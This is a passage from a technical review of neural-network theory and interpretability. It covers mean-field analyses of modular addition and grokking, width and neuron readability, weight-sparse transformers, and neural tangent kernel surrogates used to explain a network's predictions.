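Rubin and colleagues modelled training as gradient descent with added noise and weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero, and let it run until the distribution of the weights stopped changing. They did not assume that the weights were cosines. The final distribution is the same as in Bayesian learning, where every possible setting of the weights starts with a prior probability and becomes more or less probable depending on how well it fits the data. In the mean-field limit, each neuron is drawn independently from the same distribution, which depends on the network's remaining errors.

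The features then follow from the symmetry of the addition table. If we add 5 to the first number and 2 to the second, the answer goes up by 7, so the table keeps its structure. If $P$ is prime, multiplying both numbers and the answer by the same non-zero number also preserves it. The training procedure treats all the numbers alike, so the kernel computed from the trained neurons must have the same symmetries. Only waves of the form $e^{2\pi i(ka+k'b)/P}$ keep their shape when we shift the two numbers separately, so they must be the kernel's eigenfunctions.

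Because of the multiplication symmetry, every wave with $k=k'\neq0$ has the same eigenvalue. The correct answers consist entirely of such waves, so the network's average error is always the correct answers multiplied by a single number, $A$. This number is 1 before the network has learned anything and 0 when the network is perfect. A problem with thousands of weights therefore reduces to one equation for $A$.

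We should be able to find the right features for multiplication by the same reasoning, because the symmetries of its table are multiplications instead of shifts. There is no obvious way to apply this reasoning to language, where nobody can write down a comparable set of exact symmetries.

### The predicted switch from random weights

The theory also predicts how strongly a neuron carries each frequency. Let $s$ be the squared strength, which is the same for both input numbers at the values the theory favours. The probability of a given strength is proportional to $e^{-S}$, where

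$$S=P\left(s-uA^2s^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{3}s^3\right)$$

The term $s$ is the penalty that weight decay puts on larger weights. The term $uA^2s^2$ is the benefit of reducing the error, and $u$ grows as the noise in training falls. The last term comes from an extra penalty of size $\gamma$, which Rubin and colleagues added to keep the weights finite and so that they could solve each frequency separately.

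When the noise is high, $S$ is lowest at $s=0$. The weights stay random apart from small fluctuations, and the network behaves much like a fixed kernel. As the noise falls, a second minimum forms at a positive $s$. It has little effect until it is nearly as low as the first, because $P$ multiplies everything inside the brackets. With $P=401$, a gap of only 0.1 there makes the positive $s$ about $e^{-40}$ times as likely as $s=0$. Once the two minima are equally low, neurons can start carrying the frequency.

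Some neurons switch before others. As they do, the error $A$ falls, which reduces the benefit of switching for the rest and keeps the two low points level. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing water vapour, which turns into droplets a little at a time. In this mixed phase, some neurons carry a given frequency strongly and others hardly at all. When the noise is low enough, all the neurons carry it.

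We can calculate where this should happen for the paper's settings, $P=401$, a width of 1,000 and $\gamma=0.0001$, which give $u=0.000643/\sigma^4$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise level. The two low points are level when $uA^2=2\sqrt{\gamma/3}\approx0.0115$. With $A=1$ at the start, this gives $\sigma^2\approx0.236$. Once every neuron has switched, the eigenvalue for the correct answers is about 0.06, so $A=\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+0.06)$, and the same condition gives $\sigma^2\approx0.176$ and $A\approx0.75$. In the paper's numerical solution, the mixed phase runs from $\sigma^2\approx0.227$ to $0.175$, and the error falls from 1 to 0.7.

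The theory also explains why a network with random weights can only memorise. The network's kernel treats the two input numbers separately, so it gives all $(P-1)^2$ waves with non-zero $k$ and $k'$ the same eigenvalue. For $P=113$ that is 12,544 waves, almost as many as there are pairs. Since a kernel's total learnability can't exceed its number of training examples, training on 3,830 pairs can recover at most 31 per cent of the addition table, which is about the share of pairs used for training. In the mixed phase, a neuron that carries a frequency for one number also carries it for the other. This raises the eigenvalues of the waves with $k=k'$, which make up the correct answers, above most of the rest.

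### How closely experiments agree

Dmitry and Lauren describe this work as a complete explanation of the modular addition network, "experimentally verified to extremely high precision". The paper supports a weaker claim, because Rubin and colleagues do not report training any networks on modular addition, and their curves for that task are numerical solutions of their equations. They compare their theory with Gromov's experiments qualitatively. In both, the favoured weights have the same cosine form and the phases are free.

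They made their numerical comparison on a different task, where the target depended on one hidden direction in a 150-dimensional input space, through a linear part and a smaller cubic part. They trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, with a width of 700 and 3,000 examples in the basic setting. When the noise fell to about 0.18, the networks began to learn the cubic part, and some neurons lined up with the hidden direction while others stayed random. The measured distribution of neurons was closer to the predicted one in larger networks, though mismatches remained near this transition. They estimate that a fixed kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part. The comparison is good evidence for the method, but it doesn't test the predictions about modular addition.

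In a smaller experiment on the same kind of target, they changed only the width. Networks with 700 neurons showed the sudden late drop in test error that is typical of grokking. Widening the networks without adjusting the other settings to match made them behave more like the fixed kernel, and the theory predicts that at infinite width they would never learn the cubic part from so few examples.

The mathematical model of modular addition also differs from the usual experiments. The table compares the theory with a typical training recipe from *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024).

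| | Usual experiment | Rubin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | small transformer | one hidden layer that squares its inputs |
| Training pairs | often about 30% | all of them |
| Training method | AdamW, an adaptive optimiser | gradient descent with noise, run to equilibrium |
| Penalty on weights | weight decay | weight decay plus a sixth-power penalty |
| Loss | cross-entropy | squared error |
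| What brings on the change | longer training | less noise |

The theory assumes training on every pair, so there are no unseen pairs to generalise to. Its transition from random weights to Fourier features happens as the noise falls, not as time passes. It is plausible that this transition is grokking, since the same features produce the right answers on unseen pairs, but that is a further inference. Other researchers dispute that grokking is a phase transition at all. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) notes that some compare it to the slow settling of glass.

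A theory of equilibrium can't explain the delay in grokking. One proposed explanation is that the network learns the memorising solution faster, but the general solution is more efficient and eventually replaces it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this idea and treats the two solutions as the only ones that matter for the loss in modular addition.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how networks train when they start from very small weights. At first every neuron contributes almost nothing, but its weights gradually turn in a direction that would reduce the remaining error. Eventually one neuron grows large enough to affect the output, and the error drops. The large neurons then readjust together, and the cycle begins again. For a network of the same general type as Gromov's, Kunin and colleagues derive that Fourier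 features appear one after another, with the largest coefficients first. Their approximation relies on the starting weights shrinking towards zero, not on the width growing, and they have proved only for a simpler kind of network that it converges to real training. If they are right, neither Bayesian learning nor infinite width is needed to explain why these networks use Fourier features.

The infinite-width theory also treats all frequencies alike. This fits the plain networks that use every frequency (about $P/2$ of them, since $k$ and $-k$ count as the same one), but it doesn't explain why one transformer uses only a particular handful. In the version that Rubin and colleagues solve, a neuron takes up each frequency independently of the others, so after the transition every neuron carries all of them. In the multiplication networks of *The Discrete-Log Clock*, the neurons instead fall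 into groups by frequency.

Dmitry and Lauren argue that a mean-field analysis would have given researchers the trigonometric interpretation "for free" if Nanda and colleagues had never found it. They concede in a footnote that the algorithms in the two accounts combine the numbers differently (the "clock" and the "pizza"), but consider them closely related. I think "for free" is fair for the choice of Fourier features, which follows from the symmetry, but less so for the rest of the algorithm in a transformer, which the theory doesn't model.

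Their own experiment with 2,048 separately trained neurons tests the central assumption more directly, but it used a toy target and unlimited training data. The same test on modular addition would be more informative, because one could also check which frequencies the neurons learned.

### What an infinitely wide network can learn

Modular addition is a single task with an unusual amount of symmetry. A more general worry is that an infinitely wide network might solve problems in ways that no finite network could, which would make its mechanisms a poor guide to real ones. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove a theorem that partly rules this out. (Vaintrob is the Dmitry of Dmitry and Lauren.)

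The inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the target gives every list a value between $-1$ and $1$. A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of $d$, such as $d^3$, and theorists usually treat anything faster, such as $2^d$, as out of reach. For Bayesian learning at the mean-field scaling, the theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

- An infinitely wide network can learn the target from a polynomial number of examples.
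- A network of some polynomial width can learn it from a polynomial number of examples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with a small error.

Parity shows how much the choice of limit matters. A small network can compute it, so the infinite mean-field learner needs only a polynomial number of examples, whereas fixed kernels provably need more than polynomially many. But the theorem doesn't bound computing time. Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that ordinary training would find the Bayesian solution, so gradient descent could still fail on parity.

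The proof measures how hard a target is by the chance that a network with random weights already computes it accurately. At a large width $N$, this chance is roughly $e^{-Ns}$, where $s$ is called the reduced entropy. If $s=2$, for example, about one random network in $e^{200}$ would be accurate at a width of 100. Because the chance is always tiny at large width, the relevant measure of difficulty is $s$, the exponent per neuron. The theorem's three conditions hold exactly when $s$ is polynomial in $d$.

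Vaintrob and Hänni show that a small accurate network implies a small $s$ by copying the network's neurons. Suppose the network has three neurons per hidden layer and we replace each with 1,000 copies. Every neuron in the next layer now receives 1,000 times as many inputs. The scaling rule divides by the square root of the width, which offsets a factor of $\sqrt{1000}$. Dividing the weights by $\sqrt{1000}$ offsets the rest, so the total stays the same. The copies can also differ slightly. Only a few combinations of each neuron's weights have to be close to their targets, and the rest can stay random because their effects nearly cancel. How much each neuron's weights must be constrained therefore depends on the size of the small network, not on the number of copies.

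The reverse approach starts with an accurate infinite network and samples neurons from it. If the neurons were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the error from sampling $m$ of them would shrink as $1/\sqrt m$. But here the distribution depends on the data, and the relevant information could be spread thinly over a huge number of directions.

Vaintrob and Hänni handle this by dividing the directions according to their kernel eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 of them can be 0.01 or larger. The small network keeps the behaviour of the sampled neurons in the directions with these larger eigenvalues. In all the others, it replaces their behaviour with fresh random noise, and they prove that this barely changes the output. The resulting network agrees closely with the infinite one on every possible input, which is a much stronger result than a similar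 average error.

### Equal learnability without equal mechanism

Vaintrob and Hänni conclude that the mechanisms in the mean-field equations are not artefacts of infinitely many neurons, since a polynomial-size network can make the same predictions. This is reasonable, and the sampled network also shares some of the infinite network's internal behaviour. But the theorem only proves that such a network exists. A network trained at that size might produce the same outputs by a different mechanism, just as a complete lookup table and a set of rotations give the same answers to every addition problem.

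The theorem's assumptions also differ from practice. The nonlinearity must be bounded, which excludes ReLU and the squaring network that Rubin and colleagues studied, although one could cap ReLU at a high value. The inputs must be uniformly random lists of $+1$ and $-1$, unlike photographs or text.

Depth is a more serious problem. The theorem holds for networks of a fixed depth, and the powers in its bounds grow with that depth, so the bounds grow exponentially. If a network with $d$ inputs and $L$ layers of weights needed a width of $d^{2L}$, then with 30 inputs, two layers would need a width of 810,000 and ten would need about $3\times10^{29}$. The paper doesn't work out the constants in the real bounds or claim that the bounds are practical. Vaintrob hopes to remove the dependence on depth by considering only networks that respond smoothly to small changes in their inputs.

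### Many small circuits

Vaintrob conjectures that real networks may be very wide compared with each part of what they have to learn, even though they are not enormously wide compared with all of it. On this view, a large language model contains many simple circuits, such as one that continues repeated sequences and one that counts forward through the days of the week. A circuit that needs only a modest amount of data and can use many neurons might behave much like an infinitely wide network that had learned only that circuit's task.

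Vaintrob argues that mean-field theory can describe neurons cooperating in a circuit, even though it treats them as independent, because they are independent only once we know what roles, or "jobs", the layer contains. In a network that computes a logical formula, each job could correspond to one step of the formula. Thousands of interchangeable neurons might share a job, and each connection to the next layer would depend only on the jobs of the two neurons it joins. An interpretability researcher would then study the jobs instead of the individual neurons.

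Weight decay also limits the total size of the weights, so a circuit that shares the network with many others would have smaller weights than it would have on its own. Vaintrob suggests that this could put each circuit in the feature-learning regime, even in a network whose overall scaling would lead to a fixed kernel. Because the circuits share this limit, we also can't predict the whole network by solving each task separately and adding up the results.

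The main published support so far comes from modular addition, where Fourier features appear in both the infinite-width theory and small trained networks. Vaintrob also mentions unpublished work on a deeper logical task. Neither is evidence about circuits inside a language model.

He doesn't expect the conjecture to be a complete explanation. Some systems mix fixed-kernel and feature-learning behaviour in ways that require analysing both together. The cleanest results are for Bayesian learning, while real networks learn by gradient descent. Mean-field theory also assumes that removing any one neuron makes almost no difference, but researchers have found vision models in which individual neurons seem to detect particular things. If a circuit depends on one such neuron, deleting it could destroy the circuit, and averaging over the rest of the layer would not reveal what that neuron did.

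## Are wider networks themselves easier to interpret?

Widening a network does not by itself make its neurons easier to interpret, and in some experiments it has made them harder. Schoenholz and Novak wrote that width makes deep networks easier to understand, so a reader could reasonably expect a wide trained network to have clearer parts than a narrow one.

There is a good argument for expecting wider networks to be easier to interpret. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, such as dogs' ears and brickwork. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a network could do this by storing each feature as a direction across many neurons, with the directions almost at right angles to one another.

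Features can interfere with each other when a layer represents more features than it has neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features using the directions $(1,0)$, $(-0.5,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,-0.87)$, which are 120° apart. The first neuron's activation changes with all three features, so it has no single meaning. The next layer can read a feature by taking the inner product of the activations with that feature's direction and treating negative results as zero. If only the first feature is present, the three results are $1$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$, and the reading is correct. If the first two features are present together, each gets a result of only 0.5. This interference matters less when features rarely occur together, and toy models represented more features as the features became rarer.

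With a third neuron, each feature could have its own. By this argument, widening a network should make its neurons easier to interpret, and in toy models it can. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that Jermyn and colleagues reduced polysemanticity by adding neurons to each layer, which required more computation.

### Widening image networks

Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, found that single neurons were harder to interpret in a wide image network than in a narrow one. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST with either 20 or 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer, and both reached 99.0 per cent accuracy. To see what a neuron responds to, they adjusted an image until it activated that neuron strongly. The resulting images looked somewhat like digits in the narrow network but not in the wide one.

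They also looked at the whole layer using an activation atlas, which groups training images that produce similar activations, averages the activations in each group, and then searches for an image that would produce that average. The wide network's atlas was readable and showed details missing from the narrow one's, such as separate groups for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar. On CIFAR-10, networks of width 64 and 2,048 had similar accuracy (83 and 82 per cent), but only the wide one separated cars by colour and left-facing horses from right-facing ones.

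More information in a hidden layer doesn't necessarily mean more understanding, since the raw pixels already contain all the information. *Infinite-width autoencoders are cursed*, a blog post about networks that compress their inputs, points out that these networks need a narrow layer and learn nothing interesting if every hidden layer is wide. However, Gilboa and Gur-Ari made an atlas of raw MNIST pixels and found it less clear than the one made from the trained network. They also trained networks to sort CIFAR-100 images into three broad classes, then retrained only the output layer to distinguish the finer classes within them. Wider networks did better on this second task, although width made no difference to the first. So the wide networks seem to have organised the extra information usefully.

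The evidence about single neurons is weaker. Gilboa and Gur-Ari judged readability by eye, and for CIFAR-10 they used the usual starting weights with a learning rate of $1/n$, where $n$ is the width. Yang and Hu later showed that with this combination, an infinitely wide network's features don't change during training. The wide network's neurons may therefore have looked unclear partly because they had changed less from their random starting state. Repeating the experiment under µP would show how much of the effect comes from width itself.

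An earlier experiment was more encouraging. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) compares the parts of an image that activate a neuron with the parts people have labelled as, say, a bus or a dog, then counts how many different concepts have a matching neuron. Widening the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet from 256 channels to 768 produced many more matched concepts at about the same accuracy. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few more, so most of those extra channels either duplicated a concept or matched none.

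Both results could be right, because a wide layer may contain more readable neurons even though a neuron picked at random is less likely to be readable. Gilboa and Gur-Ari argue that their wide networks had no small subset of readable neurons, but they looked at randomly chosen neurons. If 20 of the 2,048 neurons were readable, a random sample of 50 would miss them all about 60 per cent of the time.

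### Asking people to read larger models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used more than 130,000 responses from crowd workers instead of a researcher's judgment. Each worker saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it weakly, then had to say which of two further images activated it more. The study covered 767 neurons (whole channels, in convolutional networks) from nine models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters.

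When the example images were real photographs, workers chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant difference between any of the models, including ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50, the pair that comes closest to isolating width. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest. The 80 per cent figure overstates how interpretable the models are, because the two images in each question were the most extreme in the dataset. When they tested two models with slightly less extreme images, accuracy dropped sharply for both.

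Because of the superposition argument, they had thought larger models might do better. The result may have been disappointing because a larger network also learns more features, so the number of features per neuron need not fall. Another possible reason is that the test covers only single neurons, so it would miss features spread across a group, like those in Gilboa and Gur-Ari's atlases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a shift in interpretability research from neurons towards directions and other patterns across a whole layer, because neurons so often respond to several things.

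Interpretability can improve with scale when designers build for it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that four measures of interpretability improved with computing power in language models that have a module for representing concepts. But these are the paper's own measures, and they are weak evidence about ordinary networks or the effect of width.

### More neurons without more weights

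Widening a network normally adds weights as well as neurons. For instance, doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the number of weights between them. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) added neurons while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed.

Their simplest task has 32 true-or-false inputs in eight groups of four, and the answer is "true" if all four inputs in at least one group are true. They first trained a network with eight hidden neurons. Then they split each neuron into two, gave each new neuron half of the original neuron's inputs, and deleted the smallest weights to return to the original number of weights. They then continued training both the original network and the split networks.

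| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, 8 neurons | 78.7% |
| 16 neurons, inputs divided at random | 88.7% |
| 16 neurons, each group of four kept together | 99.4% |

To detect a group, a neuron can use four positive weights and a negative bias (a constant added to its input), which keep it inactive unless all four inputs are true. This pattern was clear for four of the eight groups in the original network and for all eight in an expanded one, which is direct evidence that the weights had become easier to read.

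A random division helps because it is much more likely to keep one group of four inputs together than two. Two groups can interfere in a new neuron only if all eight of their inputs land in the same half, which happens in roughly one in 128 splits. A single group stays whole in about one in eight. With eight neurons to split, more than half of the groups should stay whole in at least one split, while interference between groups almost disappears.

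The experiment rules out the number of weights as the cause of the gains, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of neurons, because the new neurons also have separate inputs. When Kong and colleagues added the same number of neurons without separating the inputs, the networks generally did worse, so the researchers concluded that the gains don't come from adding neurons alone. The earlier *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2021) found that width mattered more than the number of weights in sparse networks, but it measured performance, not readability.

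On image datasets, Kong and colleagues also improved accuracy this way, mainly in networks with few neurons relative to the number of classes. Dividing the inputs by estimated features worked no better than dividing them at random, which suggests that their method had not found the true features. They measured the overlap between neurons' weights but didn't test whether people could interpret the neurons.

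Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied a similar idea to small language models. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they removed as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance. They measured interpretability by the number of connections left, with fewer being better. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with the same overall loss.

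Widening the sparse models while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improved both performance and interpretability. This is the best evidence for the literal claim that wider networks are easier to interpret, though it depends on holding the number of non-zero weights fixed, a condition Schoenholz and Novak did not mention.

Gao and colleagues also showed that they understood one of these circuits well enough to predict a mistake. The circuit detects whether a list is inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model output the wrong closing bracket, and it did. Ordinary transformers of similar ability failed in the same way.

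*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many weights in sparse models can each be explained on their own, unlike those in ordinary models. But sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

These models also move away from the infinite-width limit as they get wider. The theory's formulas rely on each neuron adding up a huge number of inputs, so that random differences average out. If a layer has a million non-zero weights, 1,000 neurons can have 1,000 inputs each, but 100,000 neurons can have only ten each, and an average over ten inputs is still quite noisy. Having few connections per neuron makes the sparse networks easier to read, but it weakens the averaging that makes the networks in the theory easier to calculate.

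### Regular statistics without readable neurons

An experiment in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* shows that a network's neurons can become much harder to interpret while its statistics stay the same. The experiment applies a random rotation to the 256 activations in a layer of AlexNet, so that each new activation is a mixture of all the old ones. If the next layer reverses the rotation, the network gives the same output for every image. The layer's similarity score for any two images also stays the same, because rotation preserves inner products. But the number of concepts with a matching neuron falls by 80 per cent.

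Similarity scores therefore don't show whether a layer has readable neurons, even when the scores stabilize as networks get wider. *How does overparameterization affect features?* (2024) cites a related finding by Morcos and colleagues that wider networks learn more similar features. This similarity makes an explanation of one network more likely to apply to another, but researchers still have to find the explanation.

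The mean-field description includes a distribution over neurons as well as similarity scores. It treats neurons as interchangeable draws from that distribution, so the distribution is the thing to interpret. Simon and colleagues likewise identify the distribution as what a hidden layer approaches as its width grows.

How easily researchers can interpret this distribution depends on its shape. If the neurons fall into a few tight clusters, a researcher can try to work out what each cluster does, and the clusters will be easier to see with 2,000 neurons than with 20. If the neurons form a smooth cloud in hundreds of dimensions, the cloud will be hard to describe however many there are. A wider network gives a larger sample of the distribution but doesn't make the distribution simpler.

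### A wide network with nothing to find

We can calculate the distribution of outputs from a wide network with random weights, but the network has no learned mechanism to discover. When Gilboa and Gur-Ari made an atlas of an untrained network, the images were unreadable. They expected similar results in the fixed-kernel regime, unless one looked only at the few directions that the output layer uses.

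Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, work out when such a network behaves like a random function, so that its output for one input tells us almost nothing about its output for another. The answer depends on the nonlinearity $\sigma$. Take two inputs whose signals have correlation $k$ at one layer, and scale the weights so that the variance stays at 1. At the next layer the correlation is

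$$C(k)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(z_1)\,\sigma(z_2)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(z)^2\right]}$$

where $z$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard Gaussians and $z_1$ and $z_2$ have correlation $k$. If $k=0$, the top of the fraction is just the square of $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]$. Two unrelated signals therefore stay unrelated only if

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]=0$$

Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, for a nonlinear $\sigma$, this condition is also enough to make correlations shrink towards zero with depth, unless one input is a multiple of the other. Tanh meets the condition, but ReLU doesn't, because its average output is about 0.4 rather than 0. After one ReLU layer, a correlation of 0 becomes 0.32 and a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.61. Subtracting 0.4 from ReLU's output makes it meet the condition, and a correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43. The result uses an approximation that ignores some small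 effects of finite width, and for most nonlinearities the width probably has to grow exponentially with depth.

They want such networks as a test case for a conjecture from the Alignment Research Center about the limits of interpretability. The original version concerns random circuits that turn one string of bits into another. If the strings have 30 bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. Each has roughly a one in a thousand chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand matches. A random circuit with no matches at all would be an astonishing coincidence.

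The conjecture is that such coincidences always have a reason. More precisely, it is that an efficient checking procedure exists that accepts some short explanation for every circuit with no matches, but accepts none for 99 per cent of random circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson propose replacing the circuits with wide random networks, and the coincidence with one in which no input from a chosen set gives an all-negative output.

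If the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves a structure interpretability researchers could detect. If it is false, inscrutable networks may be common, and we should expect to find inscrutable parts inside real AI models. The infinite-width calculation doesn't settle whether the conjecture is true. It shows how rare a behaviour is among random networks, but not why a particular network behaves that way.

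### What interpretability could get from the theory

Simon and colleagues don't expect a theory of training to settle questions of meaning by itself, since nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using pixel values. But they think it could make the assumptions of interpretability research precise and show when they fail. They list four:

- Linearity: features correspond to directions in a layer's activations.
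- Locality: particular parts of the network contain particular features and circuits.
- Sparsity: each feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
- Compositionality: complicated computations are built from simpler ones.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari found readable directions but no readable neurons in their wide networks, which seem to fit the first assumption better than the second. The toy models of superposition rely on the third assumption, because networks can pack many features into a layer only if those features rarely occur together. A theory that predicted, from the data and the width, when a network would give a feature its own neuron would help researchers know where to look for that feature.

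Simon and colleagues also want the theory to explain how mechanisms form during training, and they expect interpretability researchers to identify those mechanisms. This has already happened with the Fourier features in modular addition. Defining a feature mathematically is harder, and they list it as an open problem.

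## Can a finite network's own tangent kernel explain its predictions?

A finite network's own tangent kernel can explain part of how its predictions depend on the training data. It often reproduces the network's confidence fairly well, and it roughly predicts what the network would have learned from different data. This doesn't show that the network reaches its answers by comparing inputs with training examples.

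This kernel, the empirical NTK, is the inner product of the network's gradients at two inputs, calculated from its actual weights. To explain predictions, researchers usually compute it after training. By then the weights reflect the labels, so networks trained for different tasks have different similarity scores, which answers one of the main objections to the infinite-width kernel.

Kernel regression with a finite network's own tangent kernel is not guaranteed to reproduce the network's predictions. It reproduces those of an infinitely wide network because the kernel stays the same throughout training. According to the blog post *What is the neural tangent kernel for?* (2025), that is almost always too strong an assumption for finite networks.

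A model with two weights shows what can go wrong. Let $f(x)=u_1^2x_1+u_2^2x_2$, a network with no nonlinear activation function. Its tangent kernel is $4(u_1^2x_1x_1'+u_2^2x_2x_2')$, so it changes whenever the weights do. Suppose both weights start at 0.1 and the model trains on one example, the input $(2,1)$ with label 1. Training ends with $u_1^2=0.466$ and $u_2^2=0.068$, which fits the label. We can then compare the trained model's output for a new input, $(0,1)$, with what kernel regression gives from the same starting outputs.

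| Method | Output for $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.068 |
| Kernel from the start of training | 0.204 |
| Kernel from the end of training | 0.044 |

Neither kernel gives the right answer, because the kernel kept changing during training. But the final kernel describes the model near its trained weights, so it can predict the effect of a small change in the data even where it fails to reproduce the whole function. If we raise the label to 1.1 and retrain from the start, the output for $(0,1)$ rises by 0.0034, and the final kernel predicts a rise of 0.0035.

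Some researchers have fit a kernel machine to approximate the entire network, and others have used the kernel to predict what happens when the training data changes.

### A surrogate built from the network's kernel

*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes the first approach. Its surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network, is a kernel machine that uses a version of the network's empirical NTK.

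The trace NTK requires less computation than the full kernel, which compares every output for one input with every output for another. A classifier has one output per class, so for the 50,000 training images and ten classes of CIFAR-10, the full kernel has 250 billion entries. The trace NTK compares each output only with the same output for the other input and adds up the ten results, which cuts the matrix to 2.5 billion entries. It then rescales these entries so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself.

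They also compressed each gradient to 10,240 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves inner products. For ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, the computing time fell from 389 hours to just over one. Another kernel, the pseudo-NTK, takes even less computation because it uses a single gradient of the summed class outputs. For comparison, they built kernels from activations alone, using either the last hidden layer or several layers.

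Given a kernel $\kappa$ and training inputs $X$, the surrogate's scores for the classes are

$$W\kappa(x,X)+b$$

Engel and colleagues fitted $W$ and $b$ to the original training labels rather than the network's outputs, so the surrogate's only information about the network came from the kernel. When they fitted the surrogate to the network's outputs instead, its agreement with the network usually fell, for example from 0.78 to 0.44 for ResNet18 with the trace NTK. They suspect that the surrogate matches the network better when both solve the same training problem.

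They measure agreement with Kendall's $\tau$. They rank the test inputs by the probability that the network assigns to each input's correct class, then do the same for the surrogate. $\tau$ is the share of input pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.7 means that the rankings agree on 85 per cent of pairs.

With the trace NTK, $\tau$ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88 across eight combinations of model and dataset, and the surrogate's accuracy was at most about two percentage points below the network's. The table compares kernels on ResNet18 and on BERT, a language model that Engel and colleagues fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. "Shared errors" is the number of inputs that the network and its surrogate misclassify in the same way, divided by the number that at least one of them misclassifies.

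| Kernel | ResNet18, $\tau$ | ResNet18, shared errors | BERT, $\tau$ | BERT, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Trace NTK, compressed | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pseudo-NTK, compressed | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Activations, several layers | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Activations, last hidden layer | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

The trace NTK has the highest $\tau$ on both models, but other kernels share more errors with the network. On BERT, the kernel with the lowest $\tau$ shares the most. The most faithful surrogate therefore depends on the measure, and Engel and colleagues acknowledge that the shared-error measure complicates the comparison.

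Zero is also not always the right baseline for $\tau$. In a thought experiment, they consider two unrelated models that both almost always classify inputs correctly on a two-class task. These models have a $\tau$ of about 0.5 simply because both are accurate. A $\tau$ of 0.7 on such a task is therefore less impressive than it looks. A useful comparison would be the $\tau$ between two networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

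### Shares of a prediction and similar examples

The surrogate offers two kinds of explanation. One divides a prediction among the training examples. The share of example $x_i$ in the score for class $c$ is

$$W_{c,i}\,\kappa(x,x_i)+\frac{b_c}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. These shares add up exactly to the surrogate's score.

With the trace NTK, Engel and colleagues never found that a few similar training examples, such as other dogs for a photograph of a dog, accounted for most of the score. The examples with the largest shares contributed little compared with the thousands of others, so they warn that showing a user only the top few could be misleading. However, the spread depends partly on their rescaling of the kernel, since the shares were distributed noticeably differently without it.

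The other kind of explanation shows the user the training inputs with the highest kernel similarity, without any weights. By eye, the images selected using the trace NTK seemed related by concept, while those selected using the kernel built from several layers of activations tended to have similar backgrounds. Engel and colleagues caution that this may come from their choice of layers.

In a more objective test, they put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled them as one target class, so that the network learned to predict that class whenever an image had the square. For each test image, they then found the five most similar training images and raised an alarm if three had the square. With the trace NTK, this caught practically every marked test image with almost no false alarms. With the last-layer kernel, it caught only half, and nearly all the alarms were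 false.

This is good evidence that the network's gradients reflect the yellow square, but weaker evidence that the surrogate is faithful to the network, because a kernel can find the right training examples without producing a faithful surrogate. Without the rescaling, the trace NTK was almost as good at finding marked images, but the surrogate built from it hardly matched the network on them, with a $\tau$ of 0.13.

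### What agreement leaves open

Two surrogates can agree with a network about equally well and still explain it differently. On ResNet18, the trace NTK and the multi-layer activation kernel have $\tau$ values of 0.78 and 0.77. If one lists training images of the same kind of object and the other lists images with the same background, we can't tell from these $\tau$ values which list describes what the network did.

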